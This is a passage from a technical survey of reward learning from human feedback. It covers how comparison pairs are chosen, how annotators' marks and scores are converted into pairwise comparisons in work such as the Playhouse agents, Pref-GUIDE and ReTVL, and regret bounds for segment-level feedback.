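There may be no single right answer, because people's judgements depend on what the researchers ask. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Someone who followed these instructions would have to prefer the car about to crash. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people, or changing the question or the interface, can bring their choices closer to either the summed-reward model or the regret model. A designer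 can therefore choose a preference model first and then ask the question in a way that suits it.

### Choosing which clips to compare

If each answer provides at most one bit, asking about randomly chosen pairs seems wasteful. Several rules select pairs by uncertainty instead, but they measure uncertainty differently. Suppose two reward models predict that the owner will prefer the first clip of one pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and both predict 0.5 for another pair. Entropy sampling, which selects pairs whose average prediction is most uncertain, treats the two pairs as equally useful because both average 0.5. But the owner's answer about the second pair can't show which model is right, because both models make the same prediction. Disagreement sampling, the rule in the 2017 method, would pick the first pair.

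A third rule calculates the expected *information gain*:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

$H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. It is 1 bit when the probability of a yes is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first pair has a gain of $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, and the second has a gain of $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

The early results for active selection were mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement in Atari and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed training. In *PEBBLE*, both disagreement and entropy sampling beat random choice on the four-legged robot but did no better on two simpler ones.

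In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a new method of their own, on 12 robotics and navigation tasks. They trained each model on 8 labelled pairs, then used it to choose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. They measured how well each model predicted the answers to other comparisons.

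With simulated labels, the selection rule made a large difference. Information gain worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Information gain clearly beat random choice for three of the five methods, including ensembles. For Zhou and Biyik's own method, the advantage was too small to be statistically reliable. That method already did well with random pairs, so it had less room to improve.

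Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with labels from real people, using an existing set of crowd-sourced comparisons. This time, no method did better with active selection than with random choice. They suspect that the annotators wanted different things, while each method assumed a single set of preferences. The failure may also be because none of the methods predicted the human answers well, since a program needs a good estimate of how people will answer to pick an informative question. If it treats disagreement between annotators as uncertainty that more answers could reduce, it will keep selecting clips that no further answer can settle. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports similar difficulty in improving on random selection when training modern language models.

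## Turning marks and scores into comparisons

An annotator can only compare two clips that have enough in common. This is easy to arrange in an Atari game but hard when every episode involves a different task. Live trainers can't compare clips because they watch a single agent as it acts. In both cases, people can judge one episode at a time, and a program can later turn their judgements into pairwise comparisons for training the reward model.

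### Apples and oranges

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran into the first problem with agents that act in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house. In each five-minute episode, a person gives the agent instructions or asks it questions. One episode might involve lining up yellow fruit, and another naming the colour of a toy. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argue that such episodes are too different for people to compare easily.

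They considered running the same episode twice from the same starting point. With a real robot, someone would have to put every object back in its place before the second run. Long interactions also diverge even when they start identically. If the agent asks "the white or the red one?" in one run and silently fetches the wrong ball in the other, the rest of the conversations will have little in common.

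The team based this argument on their experience and did not measure how well people compare such episodes. The argument is also weaker when a program can easily produce two attempts at the same task, such as two summaries of one text. Another option is to ask annotators a narrower question. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes plain choices between two trajectories as ambiguous and noisy, and has annotators compare trajectories on qualities they name themselves.

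### Six pairs from two marks

Abramson and colleagues asked annotators to scan through a recording and click on moments where the agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck deserves a positive mark and wandering into a different room a negative one.

Their *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model* treats each mark as a comparison between two times in the same episode. A network estimates a utility $U_t$ from everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. For an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$, the training loss depends on the marks between them:

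- If all the marks are positive, the later time should have the higher utility, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})$.
- If all the marks are negative, the earlier time should have the higher utility, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(U_{t_1}-U_{t_2})$.
- If there are no marks, the two utilities should be about equal, and the loss is $C\,(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})^2$, where $C$ is a fixed weight.
- If there are marks of both signs, the program ignores the pair.

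Suppose the agent hears the instruction at time 0. It has picked up the duck by time 1, carried it across the living room by time 2, and wandered into the kitchen by time 3. The annotator gives a positive mark for picking up the duck and a negative mark for entering the kitchen.

| Pair of times | Marks in between | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Positive | Time 1 is better |
| 0 and 2 | Positive | Time 2 is better |
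| 1 and 2 | None | About equal |
| 1 and 3 | Negative | Time 1 is better |
| 2 and 3 | Negative | Time 2 is better |
| 0 and 3 | Both | None |

Two marks have produced five training targets. The rule for unmarked pairs also takes a missing mark to mean that nothing important changed, which ITERS does not do. An annotator who overlooks a mistake therefore trains the model to treat it as harmless.

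The marks don't show how much better one time is than another. The utilities 1, 3, 3 and 2 fit the table, but so do 1, 3, 3 and 0, even though the agent ends up better off than it started in the first case and worse off in the second. The network has to infer the sizes of these changes from other episodes, where it mostly learns how consistently people mark an event. If nine out of ten marks on a certain kind of event are positive, the logistic loss alone favours a rise in utility of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If six out of ten are positive, it favours a rise of only 0.4. A trivial event that everyone marks the same way can therefore be given a larger rise in utility than an important one on which people disagree.

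### Paying for changes in utility

The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

With the utilities 1, 3, 3 and 2, the agent gets a reward of +2 for picking up the duck, 0 for crossing the living room and −1 for entering the kitchen. The total is +1, the final utility minus the initial one. The same holds for an episode of any length, because the utilities in between cancel out, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. But here the changes in utility are the whole signal from human feedback, and the final utility can vary, so these rewards can change which policy is best.

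Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the utilities, but this doesn't matter because adding 100 to every utility would change none of the rewards. The formula also gives some protection against praise cycles. An agent that picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again gains nothing from the repetition if annotators mark the drop as well. If they mark only the pick-ups, the protection can fail, because the rule for unmarked pairs keeps the utility constant during the drop and the next pick-up raises it again.

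The method can score the weaving car's drive without comparing episodes. Suppose the owner puts one negative mark at step 7, when the car makes its third lane change in quick succession. The utility falls there, and the weaving drive ends with a negative total. The smooth drive has no marks, so its utility stays level and its total is about 0. Because the network's input includes the whole history, it can learn to lower the utility at the third lane change but not at the first two.

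In practice, Abramson and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.96$, so the total is not exactly the final utility minus the initial one. If the episode went on forever, the discounted return would be

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(U_{t+1}-U_t) = -U_0 + (1-\gamma)\,(U_1 + \gamma U_2 + \gamma^2 U_3 + \dots)$$

The second term is a weighted average of future utilities, with the most weight on early steps. The agent does best by reaching a good state quickly and staying there.

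### Five million marks

The agents had first learned to imitate recordings of people carrying out each other's instructions. Annotators then placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had a single annotator. Some recordings showed a person taking over when the agent failed, which gave the annotators clear mistakes and corrections to mark. The program also created artificial mistakes by replacing the instruction or the agent's answer with one from another episode.

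During reinforcement learning, the program replayed the recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. The agent couldn't get answers from a recording, so it had little chance to practise real conversation. It also kept learning by imitation throughout.

In live tests with people, the trained agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, 93% of the rate humans achieved in the same role. It succeeded significantly more often than an agent trained only by imitation, and it finished sooner. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, its success rate was about twice that of the imitation-only agent. The improvement was larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

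The researchers also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting objects and counting them. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on a wide range of requests. This supports using human feedback for open-ended tasks, though it doesn't show which kind of feedback is best.

In a more direct test of converting marks into comparisons, a network learned to predict at each step whether an annotator would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the predicted mark became the reward. The resulting agent beat imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on comparisons. Timing may be one reason. If two annotators mark the same pick-up half a second apart, their labels for individual steps conflict, but they agree on nearly every comparison between a time before the pick-up and a time after it. The two versions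 also differed in other ways. For example, the predicted marks were random samples, which made the reward noisier.

Abramson and colleagues never trained a reward model on the usual kind of comparison, between whole episodes, in the Playhouse. So their results show that comparisons within an episode work, but not that they work better than comparisons between episodes.

### Building towers, twice

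The team also tested whether a second round of marking would help, using only tower-building tasks. In the first round, people asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked these episodes, and the researchers trained a reward model and a new agent on the marks. In the second round, people gave the new agent similar instructions in another 66,000 episodes. The researchers then trained the reward model on both sets of marks and used it to train another agent.

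Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than humans on the tower test. New marks on the improved agent's behaviour probably helped, since a reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data. But the second reward model was also trained on more than twice as much data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no agent learned from 121,000 episodes of the original agent's behaviour.

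### Why marks may make agents short-sighted

Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce short-sighted agents. People find it easiest to judge what is happening at the moment, and the method weights every mark equally. An agent may then avoid an action that annotators often mark as a regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

For example, suppose a box blocks the shelf where the duck belongs. Annotators usually mark it as a regression when the agent knocks things about, so moving the box lowers the utility by 1. Sixty steps later, placing the duck on the shelf raises it by 3. The whole manoeuvre is worth +2 without discounting, but at $\gamma = 0.96$ it is worth

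$$-1 + 3 \times 0.96^{60} \approx -0.74$$

and the agent leaves the box alone. A higher discount factor would fix this example. It wouldn't help if annotators failed to give enough credit for the final success, or if the model learned too large a penalty for moving the box.

The researchers suggest collecting judgements of longer stretches, but this would give fewer labels. Recordings partly help, because annotators can look ahead before they judge the box. But they would have to do this consistently, and the instructions told them to mark anything not relevant to the request as negative.

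### Scores that change with time

Scores need a common scale to be comparable, but people don't keep to one. DeepMind had already found this with *reward sketching*, which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) describe in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. Annotators watched a robot episode and drew a curve of its progress. They agreed well on which moments in an episode were better than others but often used different overall scales.

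Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on the order of moments within an episode. If one frame scored more than 0.2 above another, the model had to give it a reward at least 0.1 higher. They kept one absolute standard by reserving the top of the scale for success and training the model to recognise successful frames. Sketching suits tasks with visible progress, such as stacking blocks, but they expected it to be difficult for tasks where speed matters or movements repeat, such as walking.

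A single trainer's scale can also change during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied recordings of 50 people who had scored agents live with the GUIDE method. Each person scored agents playing three visual games: Bowling for five minutes, and Find Treasure and one-against-one hide and seek for ten minutes each.

Ji and Chen used an image network to place similar behaviour close together on a map, then coloured each point by its score. Neighbouring points often had very different scores, especially in the two longer games. For one trainer, they also compared pairs of nearly identical moments at least 100 time steps apart and found that the scores differed widely.

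The maps show inconsistency, but they don't prove that the trainer's standards changed. Random or late scores would produce a similar picture. Each point also covers only three consecutive images, so two moments can look alike and still deserve different scores. For example, it is sensible to search an empty room once, but wasteful to search it a third time. The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues gives better evidence that standards shift, because the researchers controlled the earlier behaviour and everyone judged the same step.

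### Comparing only within five seconds

Pref-GUIDE assumes that a trainer's standard hardly changes within five seconds. It takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers that time, and compares each score with every other, giving 45 pairs. It then moves the window along by one score and repeats the comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the behaviour with the higher score is labelled as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs provides the reward after the trainer leaves.

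A small example shows how this can correct a mistake that regression would make. Early in training, the trainer gives 0.1 when the agent stands still and 0.5 when it explores. Later, the trainer expects more and gives −0.7 for standing still and −0.2 for exploring. Exploring gets the higher score both times. But suppose the early data contain nine moments of standing still and one of exploring, while the later data contain one of standing still and nine of exploring:

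| | Early scores | Later scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 9 × 0.1 | 1 × −0.7 | 0.02 |
| Exploring | 1 × 0.5 | 9 × −0.2 | −0.13 |

A regression model predicts the averages, so it rewards standing still more than exploring. When moments are compared within each period, exploring always ranks above standing still. These comparisons correct the model only if the agent does both within five seconds, because the program never compares moments further apart.

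Five minutes of scoring yields about 600 scores and 5,400 different pairs for training, all derived from the same 600 judgements. The moving window gives extra weight to moments that are close together, because neighbouring scores share nine windows while scores at opposite ends of a window share only one. The most common pairs are therefore half a second apart. The behaviour differs least in these pairs, and a slow reaction by the trainer can easily reverse their order.

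Ji and Chen tested both parts of the design. Performance dropped when they compared scores from the whole session instead of from short windows. This is indirect evidence that standards shift, because random errors would be just as common inside a window as outside it. Performance also dropped when they removed the rule for ties, which suggests that small differences in score were mostly noise.

### Fifty models vote

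Short windows don't help with a trainer who is careless or distracted. Ji and Chen's second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, therefore combines different people's judgements. Each of the 50 trainers has a separate reward model, and all 50 models vote on every pair. If 35 models favour the first behaviour, 10 favour the second and 5 see a tie, the label is

$$\frac{35 + 0.5 \times 5}{50} = 0.75$$

A final reward model then trains on these labels. A narrow majority pushes the two rewards apart less than a unanimous vote does, so voting restores a kind of magnitude, but it reflects how many people agree rather than how much better one behaviour is. If a minority wants something different for good reasons, voting treats their preference as noise.

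The experiments began with agents that people had trained with GUIDE for five or ten minutes. The agents then continued training alone, using different reward models, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 trainers and separately for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, whose feedback earlier work had found to be better.

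| | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual version | Beat GUIDE in all three games | Fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure |
| Voting version | Best human-feedback method in all three games | Best human-feedback method in all three games |

In Find Treasure and hide and seek, the voting version beat a reward that experts wrote using distances and explored areas. It did about as well with the top 15 trainers as with all 50. The top 15 didn't dominate the vote, since they make up 30% of the trainers and their models cast about 30% of the winning votes in each game.

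The individual version is the fairer test of conversion, because it uses the same person's scores as GUIDE. It shows that comparisons can help when the scores are good, but the result in Find Treasure shows that they don't make up for poor scores. The voting version also benefits from many more people's feedback. Ji and Chen did not test an average of 50 ordinary GUIDE models, so some of the voting version's advantage may come from combining people's feedback rather than from comparing scores.

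They tested two simpler ways of combining people's judgments. Taking the majority's choice as a yes-or-no label worked less well than keeping the share of votes. In Bowling, training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the other two games, perhaps because trainers gave conflicting labels to similar behaviour.

### The same marks as targets and as comparisons

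*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTVL, a robotics method that offers a cleaner test of converting marks into comparisons. ReTVL learns from demonstrations in which a person steering a robot arm makes a mistake and tries again. An annotator marks only the moment when the correction starts, which is easier to identify than the start of the mistake. The method assumes that the situation was better shortly before this moment and became better again shortly afterwards. It turns both assumptions into comparisons and gives less weight to pairs that include moments further from the mark.

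Outside these periods, the model learns an ordinary progress score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration. Qin and colleagues then kept the same marks but replaced the comparisons with numerical targets, lowering the progress score around each mark by hand. The model's accuracy at ranking the moments before a mistake above the moment of correction fell from 0.74 to 0.49. For the moments after the correction, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.74. This supports the claim that comparisons can be easier to learn from than numbers, though lowering the score differently might have worked better.

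Qin and colleagues used the learned scores to decide how closely a robot should imitate each part of a demonstration. Across four tasks with 20 trials each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 63% with a model that learned only from progress and 41% when it imitated everything equally. The researchers have not yet used ReTVL for reinforcement learning, and its assumption fails when a correction makes things worse.

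*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also compares moments within an episode, but its annotators label each interval as progressing, regressing or stagnant. Because stagnation has its own label, the program doesn't have to infer what a missing label means. The method adds up the predicted changes into a progress curve, and a separate prediction of task completion sets the top of the scale. On a towel-folding task, replacing labels for subtasks with these three labels raised the success rate from 78.5% to 92.3%. A new way of weighting the demonstrations raised it to 99.4%.

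Models that judge progress within an episode can often be right just by tracking the time, because later moments in a successful episode are usually better. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on videos of real robots and found that step-by-step rewards followed how far the episode had run more closely than the actual state of the task. One model that compares two moments directly detected fewer than half of the occasions when the robot lost progress it had made. Negative marks help against this shortcut because they provide examples where the earlier moment was better.

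### What gets lost

Conversion throws away the size of a difference. In Pref-GUIDE, scores of 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same label as scores of 1 and −1. An earlier method keeps some of this information. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, ask a person to score whole recorded trajectories from 0 to 10, then compare trajectories by their scores. The label for the better trajectory is

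$$\tilde\mu = 1 - \frac{1}{2\,(d+2)^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 1 gives a label of 0.944, and a difference of 8 gives 0.995. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these labels correspond to differences in return of about 2.8 and 5.3. The larger gap still counts for more, but only about twice as much instead of eight times.

Comparisons within an episode also lose any standard shared across episodes. Suppose an agent improves steadily for ten minutes, and a consistent trainer steadily raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5. The score then rises by less than 0.01 in any five seconds, far below Pref-GUIDE's margin of 0.1, so every pair is a tie. The program cannot distinguish slow improvement by the agent from a slow change in the trainer's standards, and removes both. It can still learn from larger differences within a window, but no label records the total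 improvement over the session.

ReTVL shows a milder form of this loss. Without the absolute progress score, the model became slightly better at ranking the moments before a mistake above the moment of correction. But its accuracy at telling successful episodes from failures fell from 100% to 96.7%, and its scores followed the overall course of successful episodes less closely. *Robometer* (2026) learns absolute progress within each trajectory and also compares trajectories with one another to pick up finer differences in quality.

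*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that keeps a shared standard by asking people to put single trajectories into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The program draws one trajectory from each class and trains the reward model to rank their returns in the right order. A "bad" trajectory from one episode must therefore score below a "good" one from any other. An annotator can also mark two trajectories as bad, which a comparison could only record as equal. The classes don't need fixed distances between them, so R4, like Pref-GUIDE, doesn't depend on the exact size of a score.

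In a study with eight people, who each used 4 to 12 classes, R4 produced better agents than an earlier method that assigned each class a fixed range of returns. But a shared standard brings back the problem of drift, because people may later rate as "neutral" what they once rated as "good". R4 can add or merge classes as the agent improves, though Kharyal and colleagues tested this only with simulated ratings. The people in their study rated a fixed set of recordings and never saw an agent improve.

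## How much each kind of label teaches the agent

Labelling a drive as bad places it below some standard of acceptable driving, while comparing two drives only ranks one below the other. The lack of a standard in comparisons does no harm when all episodes have the same length, but when episodes can end early, it can lead an agent to crash on purpose.

### The missing zero point

Suppose two reward models have learned from comparisons how the owner's car should drive. The first model's reward is 2 points lower than the second's at every step.

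| | Generous model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Step in lane | 1 | −1 |
| Lane change | 0 | −2 |
| Crash | −4 | −6 |
| Five steps in lane | 5 | −5 |
| Five steps with three lane changes | 2 | −8 |
| Ten steps in lane | 10 | −10 |
| One step in lane, then a crash | −3 | −7 |

Both models put the five steps in lane 3 points ahead of the five steps with three lane changes, so both predict that the owner will prefer them with probability 0.95. The models agree about every other pair of equally long clips too. Adding a constant $c$ to every step raises the totals of two $n$-step clips by the same amount, and the difference stays as it was:

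$$\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r_t + nc\Big) - \Big(\sum_{t \in B} r_t + nc\Big) = \sum_{t \in A} r_t - \sum_{t \in B} r_t$$

Comparisons of such clips can't show which model is right. The agent completes the drive under the generous model but crashes early under the strict one, where it loses 10 points for ten steps of good driving and only 7 for an early crash.

The opposite error is also possible. Knox and colleagues describe a task that costs 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing each −1 to +1 doesn't change any comparison, but it makes avoiding the goal the best policy. In their grid worlds, learning summed reward from both human and simulated preferences performed catastrophically until they corrected for this.

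Knox and colleagues' paper on the optimal advantage describes one correction, which treats the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and earns 0. Clips can then include these empty steps. A ten-step clip of the early crash would contain two real steps and eight empty ones, for a total of −3 or −7. The generous model predicts that the owner will almost certainly prefer ten steps in lane, while the strict model gives this a probability of only 0.05, so the owner's answer now distinguishes between the two models.

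Making all episodes equally long also removes the problem. Christiano and colleagues did this to hide clues about the task, and replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Knox and colleagues suspect that the zero-point problem partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned score doesn't need either correction, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

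A good-or-bad label fixes a zero point. Suppose the chance that the owner calls a clip good is $\sigma$ of its total reward. For five steps in lane, that chance is 0.993 under the generous model and 0.007 under the strict one, so a single "good" is strong evidence for the generous model. However, the owner's line between good and bad may not be the right one for the task. The trainers who praised more than they criticised also set a zero point, and it gave their agents an incentive never to finish the task.

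### When clips are shorter than the choice

Comparisons can also fail to show which side of a trade-off is better when episodes have a natural end and the annotator makes no mistakes. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in one rough step, which loses 10 points, or in two gentle steps. If each gentle step loses 4 points, the gentle route is better because it loses only 8 in total. If each loses 6, the rough step is better. An annotator who compares single steps prefers a gentle one to the rough one in both cases, so the robot can't learn from the answers which route to take.

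Two-step clips would be long enough for this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clip. Single-step comparisons also give no information about how much the agent should discount the future, since a one-step clip contains no delayed reward.

Good-or-bad labels for single steps wouldn't help the robot either, because an annotator who made no mistakes would call every step bad. A score would help, since it could show directly whether a gentle step loses 4 points or 6. Comparisons would also help if the annotator made more mistakes when two clips were closer in value, as in the earlier example of the gamble.

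### A thumbs up or down for each segment

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how much an agent gains from more frequent labels. It divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments of equal length. Each step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. At the end of each segment, the agent receives either a binary label (thumbs up or thumbs down) or the segment's total reward with noise added. The probability of a thumbs up is the sigmoid function $\sigma$ applied to the segment's total reward.

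They measure performance by *regret*, which here means the reward the agent loses while it is learning. It is a sum over all $K$ training episodes:

$$\text{regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in episode $k$. This differs from the regret of a single clip in the account of human preferences by Knox and colleagues.

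Their algorithm for thumbs first finds the rewards that best fit all the labels so far. It adds random noise to these estimates, with more noise where the labels leave more doubt, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards for one episode. The noise makes the agent try behaviour that may be better than it currently seems. The upper bound on this algorithm's regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

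For an episode of 20 steps with $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor falls steeply as the number of segments rises. The table also gives the chance of a thumbs down for two agents, one that earns 1 point at every step and one that earns 0.9.

| Segments $m$ | Steps per segment | Factor | Thumbs down at 1 point per step | Thumbs down at 0.9 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000015 |
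| 4 | 5 | 12.2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The last two columns show the cause. The logistic curve is almost flat for large totals, so both agents get a thumbs up for practically every full episode, and the labels hardly ever distinguish them. With shorter segments, the totals are smaller and fall on a steeper part of the curve. The slope is

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{e^{x} + e^{-x} + 2}$$

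which is 0.25 at $x = 0$, about 0.007 at $x = 5$ and about 0.000000002 at $x = 20$. The uncertainty of the reward estimates grows with the square root of the inverse slope, and this square root puts the 2 in the exponent.

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the problem. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, which holds for every algorithm on the hardest tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the results to tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their lower bound is proportional to

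$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)\sqrt{m}$$

The square root matters once segments are short. In the 20-step example, going from one segment to four reduces this product about 900-fold, from 22,026 to 24. Going from four to twenty, which means labelling every step, reduces it only to 7 and requires five times as many labels. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding very long segments.

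These bounds describe the worst case. In the task Du and colleagues use for their proof, good actions lead to a state that gives the maximum reward at every step, and bad actions lead to one that gives slightly less, so everything the agent does deserves a thumbs up. By contrast, a drive with as many bad steps as good ones has a total near 0, where the curve is steepest, however long the drive is. A human annotator might also raise their standards after watching many good drives and start to reject the weaker ones. Such a change causes problems for TAMER, but here it would make the labels more informative.

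Comparisons of whole episodes can also avoid the flat part of the curve. The two agents in the table earn 20 and 18 points per episode, so under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator chooses the better agent's episode with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The cancellation that hides the zero point helps here, because it removes the large total that both episodes share. But if one episode is far better, the answer is again predictable and teaches the agent little.

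Simulations support the theory. Du and colleagues ran 30,000 episodes of 100 steps in a task with nine states, using computed labels and $r_{\max} = 0.5$. Regret rose steeply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1. Liu and colleagues used 24-step episodes and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, so the exponential factor falls only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. Regret still fell substantially with more segments.

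### Why totals are different

If the agent receives each segment's total reward instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using more segments hardly helps. Ignoring logarithms, the best achievable regret grows with $\sqrt{HK}$, regardless of the number of segments, $m$. In simulations by Du and colleagues, regret barely changed with $m$.

Part of the reason is that totals have no flat region, so reports of 20 and 18 points differ by as much as reports of 2 and 0. The rest is how errors add up. Suppose each step contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. One report for all 20 steps then has an error of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ points. Twenty separate reports each have a smaller error, but if the agent adds them up to judge the whole episode, the total error is the same. Separate reports show where the reward came from, but the agent can also work this out from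 totals by comparing episodes that contain different steps.

Human scores may not behave like this, because a person who rates a drive from 0 to 10 doesn't add up a small error from each step. If their error is about the same for a long drive as for a short stretch, scoring the stretches separately could make the estimate of the drive's total worse. The result therefore applies more directly to measured quantities, such as fuel consumption, than to human scores.

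### Cutting an episode in the right places

Equal segments can split a fault in two or bury it in a long stretch of good driving. Liu and colleagues therefore let the algorithm look at each trajectory and choose where to cut it before it receives the thumbs. Their new regret bound depends on the square root of a sum over all segments, in which a segment of length $\ell$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\ell\, r_{\max})} = e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

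One long segment can dominate this sum. With $r_{\max} = 1$, dividing 20 steps into four segments of 5 gives a sum of about 602, whose square root is about 25. With segment lengths of 2, 2, 2 and 14, the sum is about 1.2 million and its square root is about 1,097. For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths give the smallest value.

In simulations with four and six segments, equal lengths also led to the lowest regret, which generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. But these simulations cut every episode in the same places for convenience, so they didn't test cuts that depend on what happens in an episode. The bound doesn't rule out a benefit from such cuts either, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether one would appear with another algorithm or a sharper analysis.

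In ITERS, the user chooses both ends of a bad stretch because of what happened in it, so the position of the mark provides information. A 20-step episode contains 210 possible stretches, and picking one can provide up to $\log_2 210 \approx 7.7$ bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, and a thumbs up or down on each of four segments provides at most four bits in total. The real gain from a mark is smaller, since many stretches are unlikely choices and the learner may already expect the fault. In the theory of segment feedback, the annotator doesn't choose the boundaries, so their position provides no such information.

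ITERS users also give only negative labels, and an unmarked stretch has no clear meaning, whereas the theory assumes that every segment receives a label. The theory also assumes that each step has its own reward and that the rewards add up. Rejecting a segment because of one dangerous moment doesn't fit this assumption, and neither does the car owner's complaint about weaving. The exponential factor is therefore a reason to avoid good-or-bad labels on long segments, but we can't use it to work out how many marks ITERS needs.

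### One label for a whole episode

With $m = 1$, the annotator judges only the complete episode. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor showed in *Reinforcement learning with trajectory feedback* (2021) that an agent can learn from noisy episode totals alone, and Du and colleagues later improved the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The agent must still know which states and actions produced each total. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and others that, if an agent sees only the total, its regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode in the worst case.

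When each episode gets a single thumb up or down, the agent can maximise either the reward behind the thumbs or the number of thumbs up. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues chose the number of thumbs up in *On the theory of reinforcement learning with once-per-episode feedback* (2021). The best action in a given state can then depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

For example, suppose the agent can end an episode by taking 2 points for certain or by tossing a coin for 6 points or nothing. The coin is worth 3 points on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward always tosses it. The chance of a thumbs up gives a different answer:

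| Points so far | Thumbs up if it takes 2 points | Thumbs up if it tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

To get a thumbs up, an agent should avoid risks after an average episode and take them after a poor one. An ordinary policy can't do this, because its actions depend only on the current state. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by treating thumbs as evidence about the reward and then maximising expected reward. This makes planning much easier, but it doesn't remove the exponential factor.

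### When comparing beats scoring

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the argument from this to scores being at least as informative as comparisons assumes people make the same errors in both tasks. The paper tests this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to score items one at a time or to compare pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

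| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in converted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising lines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, though some of the differences are small. They also took only 44% to 73% as long as scoring.

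These results are a reason for caution about methods such as Pref-GUIDE, because converting scores into comparisons can't recover the accuracy people might have had by comparing the items directly. However, none of the tasks involved judging an agent's behaviour.

A score can contain more detail than a comparison, so the label with lower error doesn't necessarily teach the agent more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons lead to better estimates when their noise is low enough. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, scores may be more useful because of their extra detail.

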